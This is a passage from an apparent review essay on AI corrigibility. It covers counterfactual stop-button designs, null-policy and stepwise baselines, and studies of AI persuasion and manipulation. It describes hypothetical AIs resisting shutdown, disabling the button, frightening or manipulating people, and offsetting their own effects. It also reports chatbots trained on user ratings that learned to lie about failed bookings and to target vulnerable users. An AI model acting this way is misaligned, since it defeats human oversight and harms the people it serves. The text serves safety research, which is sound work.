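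Suppose both coins are fair and people have wanted to stop the AI since its first day. After $t$ years, the chance that the second toss hadn't happened yet would be $2^{-t}$ if the AI had no other evidence. But if that toss had already come up tails, people would have changed their minds. Taking this into account, the chance that the second toss is still to come and will be tails is

$$\frac{\tfrac12\,2^{-t}}{2^{-t}+\tfrac12\,(1-2^{-t})}=\frac{1}{1+2^{t}}.$$

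If the AI expects to earn 10 from $V$, stopping now costs it 10 times this probability.

| Years since launch | Chance that a later toss will be tails | Expected loss from stopping now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5 |
| 1 | 33% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.3 |
| 20 | About one in a million | 0.00001 |

If the AI loses nothing by waiting, it does better by staying on, because it can still shut down later and collect its point if the second coin comes up heads. As Soares observed, it would therefore resist a shutdown in its first few days but accept one after twenty years. Designers need nearly the reverse, since they are most likely to have to stop an AI when it is new and untested.

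In this version the AI still gains nothing by trying to change people's wishes, but it has reason to prepare for the toss by keeping itself running, keeping its options open, and looking for signs that the toss has happened. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes similar behaviour when people can press a button only at one known time. Before then, the AI gathers resources and delays important decisions until it can see whether the button has been pressed. When the time is unknown, the AI also doesn't know when it can stop protecting itself.

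Removing the first coin doesn't solve the problem. The AI would then believe that people react to it normally until the remaining coin is tossed, and that afterwards their wishes no longer depend on anything it does. Soares pointed out that the AI could check whether the toss had happened by testing whether people still reacted to it, and would protect itself from shutdown until they stopped. Real people would never stop reacting, so the AI could go on protecting itself indefinitely.

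tailcalled did not defend the two-coin version. They redefined case $s$ to cover any sequence of events in which someone tries to press the button at some point, and case $f$ to cover only those in which nobody ever does. When Soares asked for a clear admission of error, tailcalled attributed this particular problem to poor writing rather than to the idea itself.

### Several coins at random times

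The new definition led to a third version, which starts with a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, nobody ever wants to stop the AI, and its score comes from $V$. If it lands heads, the score comes from $B$, and an unknown number of further coins are tossed at random times, each determining what people want until the next toss. Soares supposed an average of three further coins, again with a half-life of one year between tosses. tailcalled agreed that this was roughly the idea, but would have chosen different distributions.

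A single attempt to stop the AI now proves that the first coin was heads, so the AI has no reason to hold out for a later toss. But if nobody has tried yet, the AI can't be sure that nobody will. Suppose that after heads, the wait for the first attempt has a half-life of one year. The probability that the coin was tails is then 67% after one year without an attempt and 97% after five. Until the AI is confident, it has to divide its effort between two goals, so it would benefit from a quicker test.

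Soares again thought that the AI would frighten people. If the latest coin allowed them to want a shutdown, they would immediately show that they wanted one. tailcalled had not foreseen this objection and only partly accepted it, reasoning that frightened people might hide their intentions, so the AI could learn more by making the button easy to reach. But tailcalled conceded that some kinds of psychological pressure might make people press the button sooner.

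Another commenter thought the AI would destroy the button once it was confident that nobody wanted to use it. tailcalled agreed that this could happen if the training simulations were very long. The AI could instead choose each action to prepare both for people wanting to use the button and for nobody wanting to, however likely either seemed, but tailcalled expected this to cause other problems.

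The AI may also want strong evidence before it accepts that someone has really tried to stop it, since a camera might be faulty or an image fake. If it thinks there is a probability $p$ that it is in case $s$, and it must either shut down now or carry on, it does better by shutting down only when

$$p > \frac{V}{1+V}.$$

The AI needs to be 91% sure when $V=10$ and 99.9% sure when $V=1{,}000$. One commenter concluded that the AI would have reason to disable anything that could shut it down before it was sure. tailcalled agreed that designers would have to balance the two scores against how bad it would be to stop by mistake or fail to stop.

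### A whole path of wishes

Soares then proposed a fourth version, in which infinitely many coins determine how strongly people want to stop the AI at every moment. The AI is certain that nothing it does can change the strength of this desire at any moment. If the desire ever rises above a fixed threshold, $B$ determines the AI's score, and otherwise $V$ does.

Frightening people is now useless, because the path also determines how they will respond to being frightened. If their wish to press the button crosses the threshold, that fixes the AI's goal permanently, so the AI has no reason to wait for a later change of mind. While the wish could still cross the threshold, the AI has reason to watch people closely, but not to manipulate that wish.

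Soares called this progress, writing "I can't break this one in 30s". He granted that an AI with this belief would see no reason to deceive people about whether its aims conflicted with theirs. He thought the proposal had the core of a good idea, but it did little to make him expect a satisfying solution.

tailcalled was less satisfied with this version. With endless coin tosses, people would almost certainly want to stop the AI at some point, so it would simply press the button itself. If the wish had an independent 10% chance of crossing the threshold each year, for example, it would stay below it for fifty years with a probability of only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Designers could avoid this by giving half the total probability to paths that never cross, which would restore the even split between the original two cases.

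### What the false belief costs

In reality, people's wishes depend on what the AI does. Soares was uneasy about an AI that had to believe, or act as if it believed, something false. He pointed out that others could win money from it by betting on whether people would want to stop it once it behaved alarmingly. tailcalled imagined a $100,000 bet that would tempt the AI into doing something very unsafe, because it wouldn't expect the act to make anyone stop it.

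In *Addressing three problems with counterfactual corrigibility*, Ryan Carey (2018) calculates the loss for a similar design, which gives equal weight to the button being pressed and unpressed. A person has a finger on the button and is 99% likely to press it. A coupon that pays \$1 if they don't is worth about 1 cent, but the AI will pay up to 50 cents for it. tailcalled's design sets people's wishes instead of the button, so its AI would understand what the finger meant. But it could still overpay for a coupon that pays out if nobody tries to stop the AI after it does something outrageous.

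Carey doubts that designers can avoid such bets entirely. If how much the AI cares about a shutdown depends only on how likely it thinks one is, a faulty model could lead it to believe that nobody will press the button, and it would then resist if someone did. Giving shutdown a guaranteed minimum weight prevents this, but makes the AI overestimate the probability of a shutdown. If the minimum is 1%, the AI will pay about a cent for a coupon that pays \$1 if someone presses the button, even when it knows nobody will. Carey suggests that this matters little if shutting down takes few resources.

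The AI may also ignore useful warnings that the button will be pressed. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which formalises an idea of Chris Olah's, prompted an example in which a fair coin lands, the AI makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then someone presses a button if the coin was heads. Suppose a paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and every other result is worth nothing. An AI that made a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails would average 2.5, but an AI that treats the press as unrelated to anything earlier always makes paperclips and averages 1.5.

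Similarly, if tailcalled's AI caused an accident that would horrify anyone, it would not take the accident itself as a sign that people were about to stop it. It would wait for them to show that they wanted to stop it, and could do more damage in the meantime.

*A shutdown problem proposal* divides the AI into two subagents that must agree on each action. One acts as if somebody will certainly press the button, and the other as if nobody will. A commenter noted that this AI could also lose money to better-informed agents. John Wentworth, who wrote the proposal, replied that he would first try adding a third subagent that bets according to accurate beliefs, but he didn't know whether this would again give the AI a reason to influence the button. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues more generally that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance,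 and that whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how likely AI systems are to resist shutdown.

Soares compared tailcalled's design with one he knew from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. In both, a hidden variable that the AI can't affect determines whether it should stop. MIRI's AI acts as if it should stop once someone presses the button, but doesn't treat the button as evidence about this variable. In tailcalled's design, the AI does treat the button as evidence, but believes its actions can't influence whether anyone presses it. This gives the AI a reason to keep the button working, but Soares thought the design made its beliefs more false and more fragile.

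Those beliefs may not last once the AI leaves training. Soares expected an intelligent system to notice that people's wishes to stop it were a strange exception to the physical laws that explained everything else. Once it saw real people react to it, it could correctly conclude that it had some control over whether they tried to stop it. It would then again have a reason to manipulate them whenever it expected to earn different amounts from $B$ and $V$. tailcalled thought that a neural network might learn the exception, because every training example would support it.

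In a follow-up a few weeks later, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* (2021), tailcalled conceded much of this for tasks that require continuing feedback. In their example, an AI chooses food for a meetup. In training, the AI earns its reward by bringing a secretly chosen food, and people's comments about what they want depend only on that choice. In the real world, people object to a dish just after the AI suggests it. After enough objections, the AI can work out that people are responding to its suggestions. It then has no reason to respect their comments, because it can no longer learn from them which food will earn a reward.

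The same thing could happen by chance in training, but too rarely to teach the AI much. If one simulated objection in ten happens to follow a suggestion, the chance that ten in a row will do so is one in ten billion. So an AI that abandons its false belief after ten such coincidences would lose almost nothing in training.

tailcalled still defended the design for a stop button, on the grounds that the AI would shut down soon after people turned against it, before it had seen much evidence that they were reacting to its behaviour. This seems plausible if the first sign of opposition leads straight to a shutdown. But people might complain about the AI for months, or repeatedly discuss stopping it, before anyone reached for the button. By then it could have learned that their wishes depended on what it did, and still have time to influence them.

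## Comparing people with how they would be if the AI now fell silent

tailcalled's AI leaves people's wishes alone because it falsely believes that it can't change them. Another approach lets the AI know that it can change people, and penalises it for doing so. Since people's values also change by themselves, designers need something to compare them with, and an obvious choice is what people would value if the AI did nothing. They also have to decide when this inactivity is supposed to begin. It could begin with the AI's first action, like the default policies fixed at launch, or at whatever moment the AI is now choosing what to do. In the second case the branch point moves forward with the present, and everything the AI has already done is shared history.

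### Harms's formula and the null policy

In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a formula for *corrigibility*, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let the person it works for, its *principal*, understand and correct it. The score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi) = \text{empowerment}(\pi) \times \operatorname{sim}\big(P(V \mid \pi),\, P(V \mid \pi_0)\big),$$

where $V$ stands for the principal's values and $\pi_0$ is the null policy of doing nothing. Empowerment is the power the principal has under $\pi$ minus the power they would have under $\pi_0$. Power here means that a person's actions make the world go better by their own values. A queen whose servants bring her favourite dish whatever she orders has no power over her diet, because her orders make no difference.

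An AI that maximised empowerment alone might reshape its principal's values if that gave the principal more power. The second factor discourages this. It is 1 if the principal's values are distributed exactly as they would be under the null policy, and it falls towards 0 as the two distributions diverge. The counterfactual world therefore limits how far the AI may change its principal, whereas in earlier designs it supplied the AI's goal.

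As one possible measure of similarity, Harms suggests $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose the principal would be equally likely to end up valuing A or B without the AI, and the AI's policy makes B 80% likely. Then

$$D = 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19,$$

and the similarity is about 0.82. The AI loses 18% of its score, but it will accept that loss if changing the principal's values increases their empowerment by more than about 21%.

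Harms admitted that this factor penalises good advice along with manipulation. It discourages the AI from helping people change in ways they would welcome, even by something "as benign as talking about the history of philosophy". He used it because he knew of no better formula. He later withdrew the whole proposal after finding that an AI could score well by making the world terrible by most people's standards. That fault came from how he measured power, but the comparison with the null policy also has problems.

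A commenter asked Harms what the world would be like if the AI followed the null policy, and how people's values would develop there. Harms had already noticed that people would probably switch off an AI that did nothing and build another that worked. If the second AI then brainwashed them, the real AI would have a reason to produce the same result. The commenter also objected that the AI couldn't protect its principal from manipulation by others, even at the principal's request. Harms agreed, and thought the AI might even end up manipulating people on behalf of whoever would have influenced them in its absence.

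His remedy was to make the inactivity very short. Suppose a quantum coin has a one in $10^{30}$ chance each minute of freezing the AI. The AI compares its principal's values with what they would be if the coin had frozen it for this minute only. Those values would be close to the principal's current ones. The AI could build the principal a fortress against outside manipulators if asked. Over the years, the principal's values might move far from what they would have been if every toss had frozen the AI, but the AI would no longer make that comparison.

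A short freeze also avoids some of the problems with a failed launch. People are unlikely to panic or build a replacement because a machine pauses for a minute, and the AI doesn't have to model a world that has gone years without it. But because the freeze always starts in the present, the history that the two scenarios share keeps growing.

### The same choice in work on side effects

Researchers who study *side effects*, the unwanted changes an AI causes while doing its task, have also had to decide when the imagined inactivity begins. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward at each step, based on how far the actual state of the world, $s_t$, is from a baseline state, $s'_t$. It compares three baselines.

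| Baseline | What the agent compares the present with | Behaviour it can encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent started | Preventing changes that have nothing to do with the agent |
| Inaction from the start | The world if the agent had never acted | Undoing its own work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither of these |

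Two small test environments show the first two problems. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so an agent with the starting-state baseline may take the dish off the belt. In the other, a vase will fall off the end of the belt and break unless the agent removes it, which earns the agent a reward. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. In their experiments, agents with the stepwise baseline avoided both behaviours with every distance measure tested.

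Turner, whose objection to counterfactual oracles appeared earlier, developed a stepwise method with two colleagues. In Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), the agent has a set of auxiliary goals and avoids changing how well it could pursue them. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well it could do at auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $a_0$ is doing nothing, the penalty is proportional to

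$$\sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)\,\big|.$$

Both terms start from the same state $s$, so both include whatever the agent did to bring that state about. The stepwise agent passed all five tests, including one where it could disable its off-switch. A version that used inaction from the start as its baseline failed only the test with the vase.

Newer designs build on this penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the penalty's strength while the system runs, and Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses an extended version as one of five parts of an agent's score.

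Offsetting would be alarming if an AI's work involved people's values. Suppose an AI teaches someone philosophy and they come to care about something new. If the AI compares them with how they would be if it had never acted, it has a reason to make them forget the lesson. Harms noticed that his original formula might lead an AI to brainwash its principal for this reason. A stepwise comparison removes the incentive, because by the next day both of the worlds being compared include the lesson. For the same reason, it would also remove the AI's incentive to correct a lie it had told.

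### Three small pushes

Suppose a person is equally likely to choose A or B, and an AI would benefit if they chose B. The designers allow any action that changes the probability of B by at most 10 percentage points, compared with the AI staying silent. The AI has three messages, each of which raises that probability by 10 points. This figure is only illustrative, since a message's real effect is an empirical question. If the AI falls silent, the probability stays where it is.

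| Step | Chance of B if the AI falls silent now | Chance of B if it sends the message | Change since the last step | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 2 | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 20 points |
| 3 | 70% | 80% | 10 points | 30 points |

Every message passes the stepwise test. A test that measured change from the start would stop the AI at the second message, and either test would stop a single message that moved the person by 30 points.

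Using Harms's measure of similarity instead of a fixed limit doesn't help much. The three steps have similarities of about 0.98, 0.98 and 0.97, which multiply to 0.93, whereas a comparison from the start gives 0.82. If the AI splits the same change into thirty pushes of one point each, the product is about 0.99. The penalty for a small change shrinks roughly with the square of its size, so an AI can make the total penalty arbitrarily small by moving slowly enough.

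A penalty proportional to the size of each change would be harder to evade. Three changes of 10 points would incur the same total penalty as one of 30, and the penalties of Krakovna and Turner add up in roughly this way. However, the total also grows when the changes cancel out. A long, open-minded conversation that moved someone 10 points towards B and back fifteen times would incur a penalty of 300, although it left them where they began.

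The two baselines also differ in how long the penalty lasts. With a proportional penalty and a comparison from the start, the AI incurs a penalty of 10 at the first step, 20 at the second, and 30 at every step after that for as long as the person still leans towards B. After a hundred steps its penalties total 2,970, while the stepwise AI's total stays at 30. The continuing penalty gives the AI a reason to avoid lasting changes and to reverse those it has made. The stepwise AI has neither reason after the third message.

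The same drift can occur as a side effect if the articles an AI recommends slightly favour B and each recommendation passes the stepwise test.

### Effects that arrive late

A stepwise comparison can also miss a single large effect that takes time to appear. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact a moment later. Krakovna and colleagues point out that by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. They therefore have the agent predict two futures, one in which it takes its latest action and then does nothing more, and one in which it does nothing from the start. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt.

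Turner and his colleagues compared such futures at one later time, which leaves out anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at all later times, but gave each step less weight than the one before. If each step is a day and has 99% of the weight of the previous day, an effect that begins after a year and then lasts forever gets $0.99^{365}$, or about 2.6%, of the weight it would get if it began immediately. So an AI could still do something today that slowly changes what a child will value as an adult, and receive only a small penalty.

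These predictions help when one action has a delayed effect that the agent can foresee. They don't reveal the three small pushes, because at the third step both predicted futures start with a person who is already 70% likely to choose B.

Doing nothing can also be a bad standard. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The agent therefore isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, suppose someone depends on an AI so much that, if it fell silent, they would turn to an online group that would win them over to B. The AI could then persuade them to choose B without being penalized. If it had foreseen this, it would have been penalized when it made them dependent, but if the dependence grew a little each day, each day's penalty might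 have been too small to matter.

A stepwise AI also has no reason to correct its mistakes. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) distinguishes harmful offsetting, such as putting the vase back on the belt, from useful offsetting, which prevents delayed side effects. For example, an agent that opens a door on its way to a shop may need to close it afterwards to prevent later damage. The stepwise method removes the incentive for both kinds.

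An AI that influences people can be penalised more for correcting a mistake than for making it. Suppose the AI realises that its three messages were misleading and that a frank correction would return the person to an even chance of choosing A or B. If it stays silent, the person remains 80% likely to choose B, so the correction counts as a large new influence. The correction's similarity to silence is 0.80, which results in a heavier penalty than the three messages received together.

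*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* suggests returning to a baseline of inaction from the start, which permits offsetting, and using the task reward to mark which effects the designers want the agent to keep. This is reasonable for the vase, because the task is to take it off the belt. To apply this to people's values, the designers would have to specify in advance which changes of mind they want the AI to cause.

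*Low impact agency* (2023) discusses a compromise in which the comparison covers a window of several steps. Within the window, the agent can still gain by offsetting its own actions, including some that may be desirable, and effects that arrive after the window are not penalized. A window of three steps would catch the messages in the table, but an AI could spread the same 30 points over three windows by acting more slowly.

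### Petrov's breakfast

These comparisons all measure how much an AI changes people. Armstrong's *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* shows that the size of the change may not settle whether the AI manipulated anyone. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning that five nuclear missiles had been launched towards his country. He disobeyed orders by not passing the warning on, which may have prevented a nuclear war.

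Now suppose Petrov had porridge that morning and would have made the opposite decision if he had eaten eggs. Armstrong doesn't think that merely knowing this takes away Petrov's free will. But suppose somebody gave him the porridge to determine his decision. Armstrong calls this manipulation, and contrasts it with coercion, as when a gunman forces Petrov not to report the missiles.

The porridge affects Petrov in the same way whether or not anyone chose it for that effect, so a test that compares him with how he would have been without it gives the same result in both cases. If the comparison starts only when the satellites report the missiles, the test shows no influence, because Petrov has already eaten the porridge in both of the worlds being compared. An AI could detect the effect by predicting at breakfast how the day would go, but it would still have to decide whether serving porridge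 was wrong.

The AI can't avoid the problem by doing nothing, either. Armstrong imagines an AI butler that has to serve Petrov something or let him go hungry, and letting him go hungry also has consequences. Suppose Petrov would pass the report on if he went hungry under the null policy. He would also pass it on if he ate eggs, but not if he ate porridge. An AI that tried to keep Petrov as he would be without it would therefore serve the eggs and risk a nuclear war.

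Armstrong's answer is a form of indifference. The AI may know how breakfast will affect Petrov's decision, but it should ignore that effect when choosing breakfast. It might serve porridge because Petrov likes it, or because there are no eggs. This rule depends on how the AI made its choice, so it can separate innocent choices from manipulative ones however long ago breakfast was. The rule also allows large accidental effects, and Armstrong leaves its exact definition for later.

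Commenters disagreed about whether ignoring a known effect is good enough. One compared it to handing a child a lethal weapon that looks like a water pistol, since an adult who knows what will happen is responsible. Another suggested the butler could tell Petrov how breakfast would affect him so he could resist the influence if he wanted, though this would become harder as the AI became much more intelligent than he was. A third thought an AI ought to choose the porridge if that would prevent a war. Armstrong agreed that saving the world was clearly good, but he still valued some degree of non-manipulation, which some ideas about corrigibility also require.

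Another proposal was to check whether the result depends on the person. If someone asks an AI for help choosing shoes and would end up with blue ones whatever they had wanted at first, the AI is probably manipulating them. A reply pointed out that if the shop had only blue shoes, telling the customer so would have the same effect.

### Counsel and manipulation

Steven Byrnes studies how to build safe AI systems whose motivation resembles that of the human brain. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he reviews many ways to distinguish good counsel from manipulation. He concludes that none provides a definition precise enough that such a system could care about it and would not find ways around it.

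Byrnes thinks people call something manipulation when they trace a person's action back to somebody else's will. If Bob lies about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, the press seems to be Bob's doing. But this treats a person's will as if it had no causes of its own, and Ahmed's honest wishes also come from his biology, his upbringing and what others have told him. Byrnes expects that an AI that understands these causes well will find the distinction between manipulation and other influence less and less meaningful. He adds that people tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

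One commenter replied that deception, at least, doesn't require a mysterious free will. One party tells another falsehoods or half-truths that predictably lead the other to act on false beliefs in ways that serve the first party's preferences. This account covers Bob's lie, but another commenter observed that a speaker can also manipulate someone by carefully choosing which truths to tell, leaving them with more accurate beliefs than before.

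Byrnes thought that Harms had understated how bad the null-policy comparison was, because even plain, true information can change what a person wants. Harms replied that his formula concerns *terminal values*, the things a person wants for their own sake, and not the plans they make to get them. In his example, an accident closed his road home, and he took another route but still wanted to get home. An AI could tell him that a shop was closed, which would change his plan to go there, but it should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering.

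Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the objection and added a note to his essay. He had been thinking of only two standards, what a person is trying to do now and what they would want after unlimited reflection, and Harms's distinction lies somewhere between them. The distinction still didn't solve Byrnes's own problem, because he didn't know how to give a brain-like AI such an abstract goal.

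Harms's reply still allows much ordinary advice. The pig example is less clear. Someone who already cares about all suffering but believes that pigs feel nothing may learn from a true story that they do. This changes the person's beliefs and plans but not their terminal values. Someone else might hear the same story and begin to care about pigs for the first time. To apply the distinction, the AI needs a good model of what each person values for its own sake, and people often don't know this about themselves. The distinction also doesn't address earlier influence. If the AI changed someone's terminal values last year, a comparison that starts now will protect the changed values.

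The standard of unlimited reflection might do better. On this view, an AI counsels people if it moves them towards what they would conclude on their own with endless time and good conditions, and manipulates them if it moves them away from that. Byrnes considers the idea worth pursuing, but asks whether such reflection has a definite result, and whether a person might go mad before reaching it. If the reflection starts from the person as they are today, whatever the AI has already done to them may also affect where they end up.

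Byrnes also considers Armstrong's kind of indifference, and sees much to like in an AI that provides information without trying to steer what people end up wanting. But he wants AI to help people understand difficult and important things, including the risks of AI itself. A good teacher notices where a pupil is confused and works out how to correct it, so the teacher has to care what the pupil ends up believing. Since beliefs and desires affect each other, the teaching also influences what the pupil wants. One commenter suggested that the AI could aim for people to understand its evidence fully without aiming for any particular conclusion. That would preserve much of what a teacher does, though the AI would still choose which subjects to explain.

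Byrnes thinks penalties for side effects don't solve the problem either, because good advice and manipulation can both change a person's goals and have large consequences. He also thinks attainable utility preservation assumes that people choose freely, when their choices have causes that an AI can influence.

Finally, the AI could rely on people's own judgement of which kinds of influence are acceptable. Several commenters thought this would work well enough in practice. One suggested instructing the AI to report anything its user might consider manipulative, so that the user could veto it. Byrnes worries that an AI with other goals could gradually shift human judgement and culture, and so change what people consider acceptable. Another commenter objected that he could foresee accepting each step towards a result that he now regarded as severe manipulation. In the example of the three messages,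 the person who approves the third is already 70% likely to choose B. Asking the person before they read the first message would avoid this, but they would then have to judge the third without anything they might have learned from the first two.

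## How far an AI can shift people before the branch

The last example assumed that each message moves a person by 10 percentage points, but how much early influence matters in practice depends on the real figure. An AI can do little with a month of shared history if a month of conversation barely moves people, while even a day may be too much if one conversation moves them a long way. Recommender systems are a good place to start, because they choose content for the same users over long periods and can change what those users like.

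### Which version of a person to satisfy

Carroll and colleagues, who gave the example of Bob and the conspiracy content, describe a person by a *cognitive state*, written $\theta$. It covers everything that affects how the person rates the system's actions, including beliefs, moods and preferences. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. An action $a_t$ can change the person as well as the state of the world, $s_t$, so the model gives a probability for each combination of next world and next cognitive state:

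$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

The same person can therefore give the same action different ratings, so the designers have to decide which ratings to add up. Suppose the system runs for $H$ steps while the person changes from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_H$, and let $\pi_0$ be the null policy.

As before, Bob rates the content at −100 while he dislikes it and at 100 once he is a conspiracy theorist. He also rates doing nothing, at 10 in the first case and −100 in the second. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original state. Over three steps, the best policies and their scores are:

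| Ratings that count | Reward function at step $t$ | If Bob starts out disliking the content | If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | $R_{\theta_0}$ | Never show it (30) | Always show it (300) |
| Current | $R_{\theta_t}$ | Always show it (100) | Always show it (300) |
| Final | $R_{\theta_H}$ | Always show it (300) | Always show it (300) |
| Naturally evolved | $\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_0)\,R_\theta$ | Never show it (30) | Show it once, then stop (120) |

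Under current ratings, converting Bob scores 0 in total over two steps, while leaving him alone scores 20. Under final ratings, converting him scores higher than leaving him alone even over a single step, because the converted Bob rates the act that converted him. Naturally evolved ratings avoid the lock-in that initial ratings cause when Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist. If the system did nothing, Bob would lose interest after one step, so from then on the system is scored by the ratings of a Bob who doesn't want the content.

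When an AI is scored by people's current ratings, influencing them can lower its score at first but raise it later. Carroll and colleagues prove that this can be worthwhile in settings where a person has two possible reward functions and one action permanently switches the person from one to the other. If the system can get more reward per step after the switch than it ever could without it, switching is worthwhile over a long enough horizon. Likewise, a longer shared history gives an AI more time to change people, and a longer run after the branch point gives it more time to benefit from the change.

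Naturally evolved ratings are the closest of the four to the counterfactual designs because they come from a person who never dealt with the system. They can still reward harmful influence. In another of the paper's examples, Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. If the system pushes him into poetry, he comes to dislike the life and rates it at −10 per step. Both his initial and his naturally evolved ratings favour the push, because in both cases he has never lived as a poet. The system therefore leaves him worse off by his own later standard, even though it can't alter the ratings that count. Off-branch people could make the same mistake by choosing a goal whose results they have never experienced.

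Stricter objectives tend to rule out almost everything. One allows only policies under which the person's reward function evolves exactly as it would have without the system. In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is then the only optimal policy. Another allows a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition. Optimizing just one step ahead is less restrictive, but a system that does this serves clickbait, which users enjoy at first but which then puts them off its recommendations.

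The payoffs alone can't determine which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues use the same four payoffs for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but is glad of it once she is energised. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob, and a rule based only on the payoffs can't distinguish the two cases.

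Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had earlier simulated how such incentives affect a group of users. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove the users' preferences towards a single point, and a short-sighted one did the same less strongly. The researchers used a recommender that picks content at random as a stand-in for having none. On their measure of unwanted change, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than one with a penalty for moving users away from this random baseline. The simulated users changed according to a formula from earlier research, so the experiment shows how optimisation affects people who are that malleable, without measuring how malleable real people are.

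### Learning to manipulate from user feedback

Developers create a similar incentive when they train a chatbot on its users' ratings, such as a thumbs up. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's answers, and the researchers retrained it on those ratings over several rounds.

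Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, the chatbot learned to claim the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or theft if the user wanted that encouragement. Even when only 2% of users would reward such answers, the chatbot learned to recognise those users by background details suggesting they were gullible or dependent on it, while still giving everyone else suitable advice.

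Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the behaviour, although it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the data helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, and Williams and colleagues consider the simulated feedback realistic only for certain minorities of users. But other simulations have found similar results. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), making 10% of the users biased raised a model's deception rate from about 27% to 31%. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that when models compete for the approval of simulated audiences, for example to sell products, their performance improves slightly and their deception increases sharply.

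Some evidence also comes from real users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that it might weaken people's control over their own beliefs and choices. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some worrying cases, Claude confirmed users' stories of persecution or wrote personal messages that users apparently sent word for word. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential, so training on their ratings could make such conversations more common.

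None of these models stood to gain from a goal that people would choose later, but such habits could still influence the people who set a model's goal. Averaging over all users might also hide the effect on a few susceptible people, which matters if only a small group chooses the goal.

### One conversation and eight weeks

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how far AI can move real people's opinions, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

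Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved people 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

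The AI's advantage in arguing about policy seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Under those limits, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Similar limits on an AI's conversations before the branch point might therefore reduce its influence to that of a skilled human, which is still considerable.

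*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) similarly found, in two survey experiments with 19,145 people, that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But in experiments like these, researchers make sure a persuasive conversation takes place.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conversations where people chose their own topics. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used the same chatbot without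 these instructions, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

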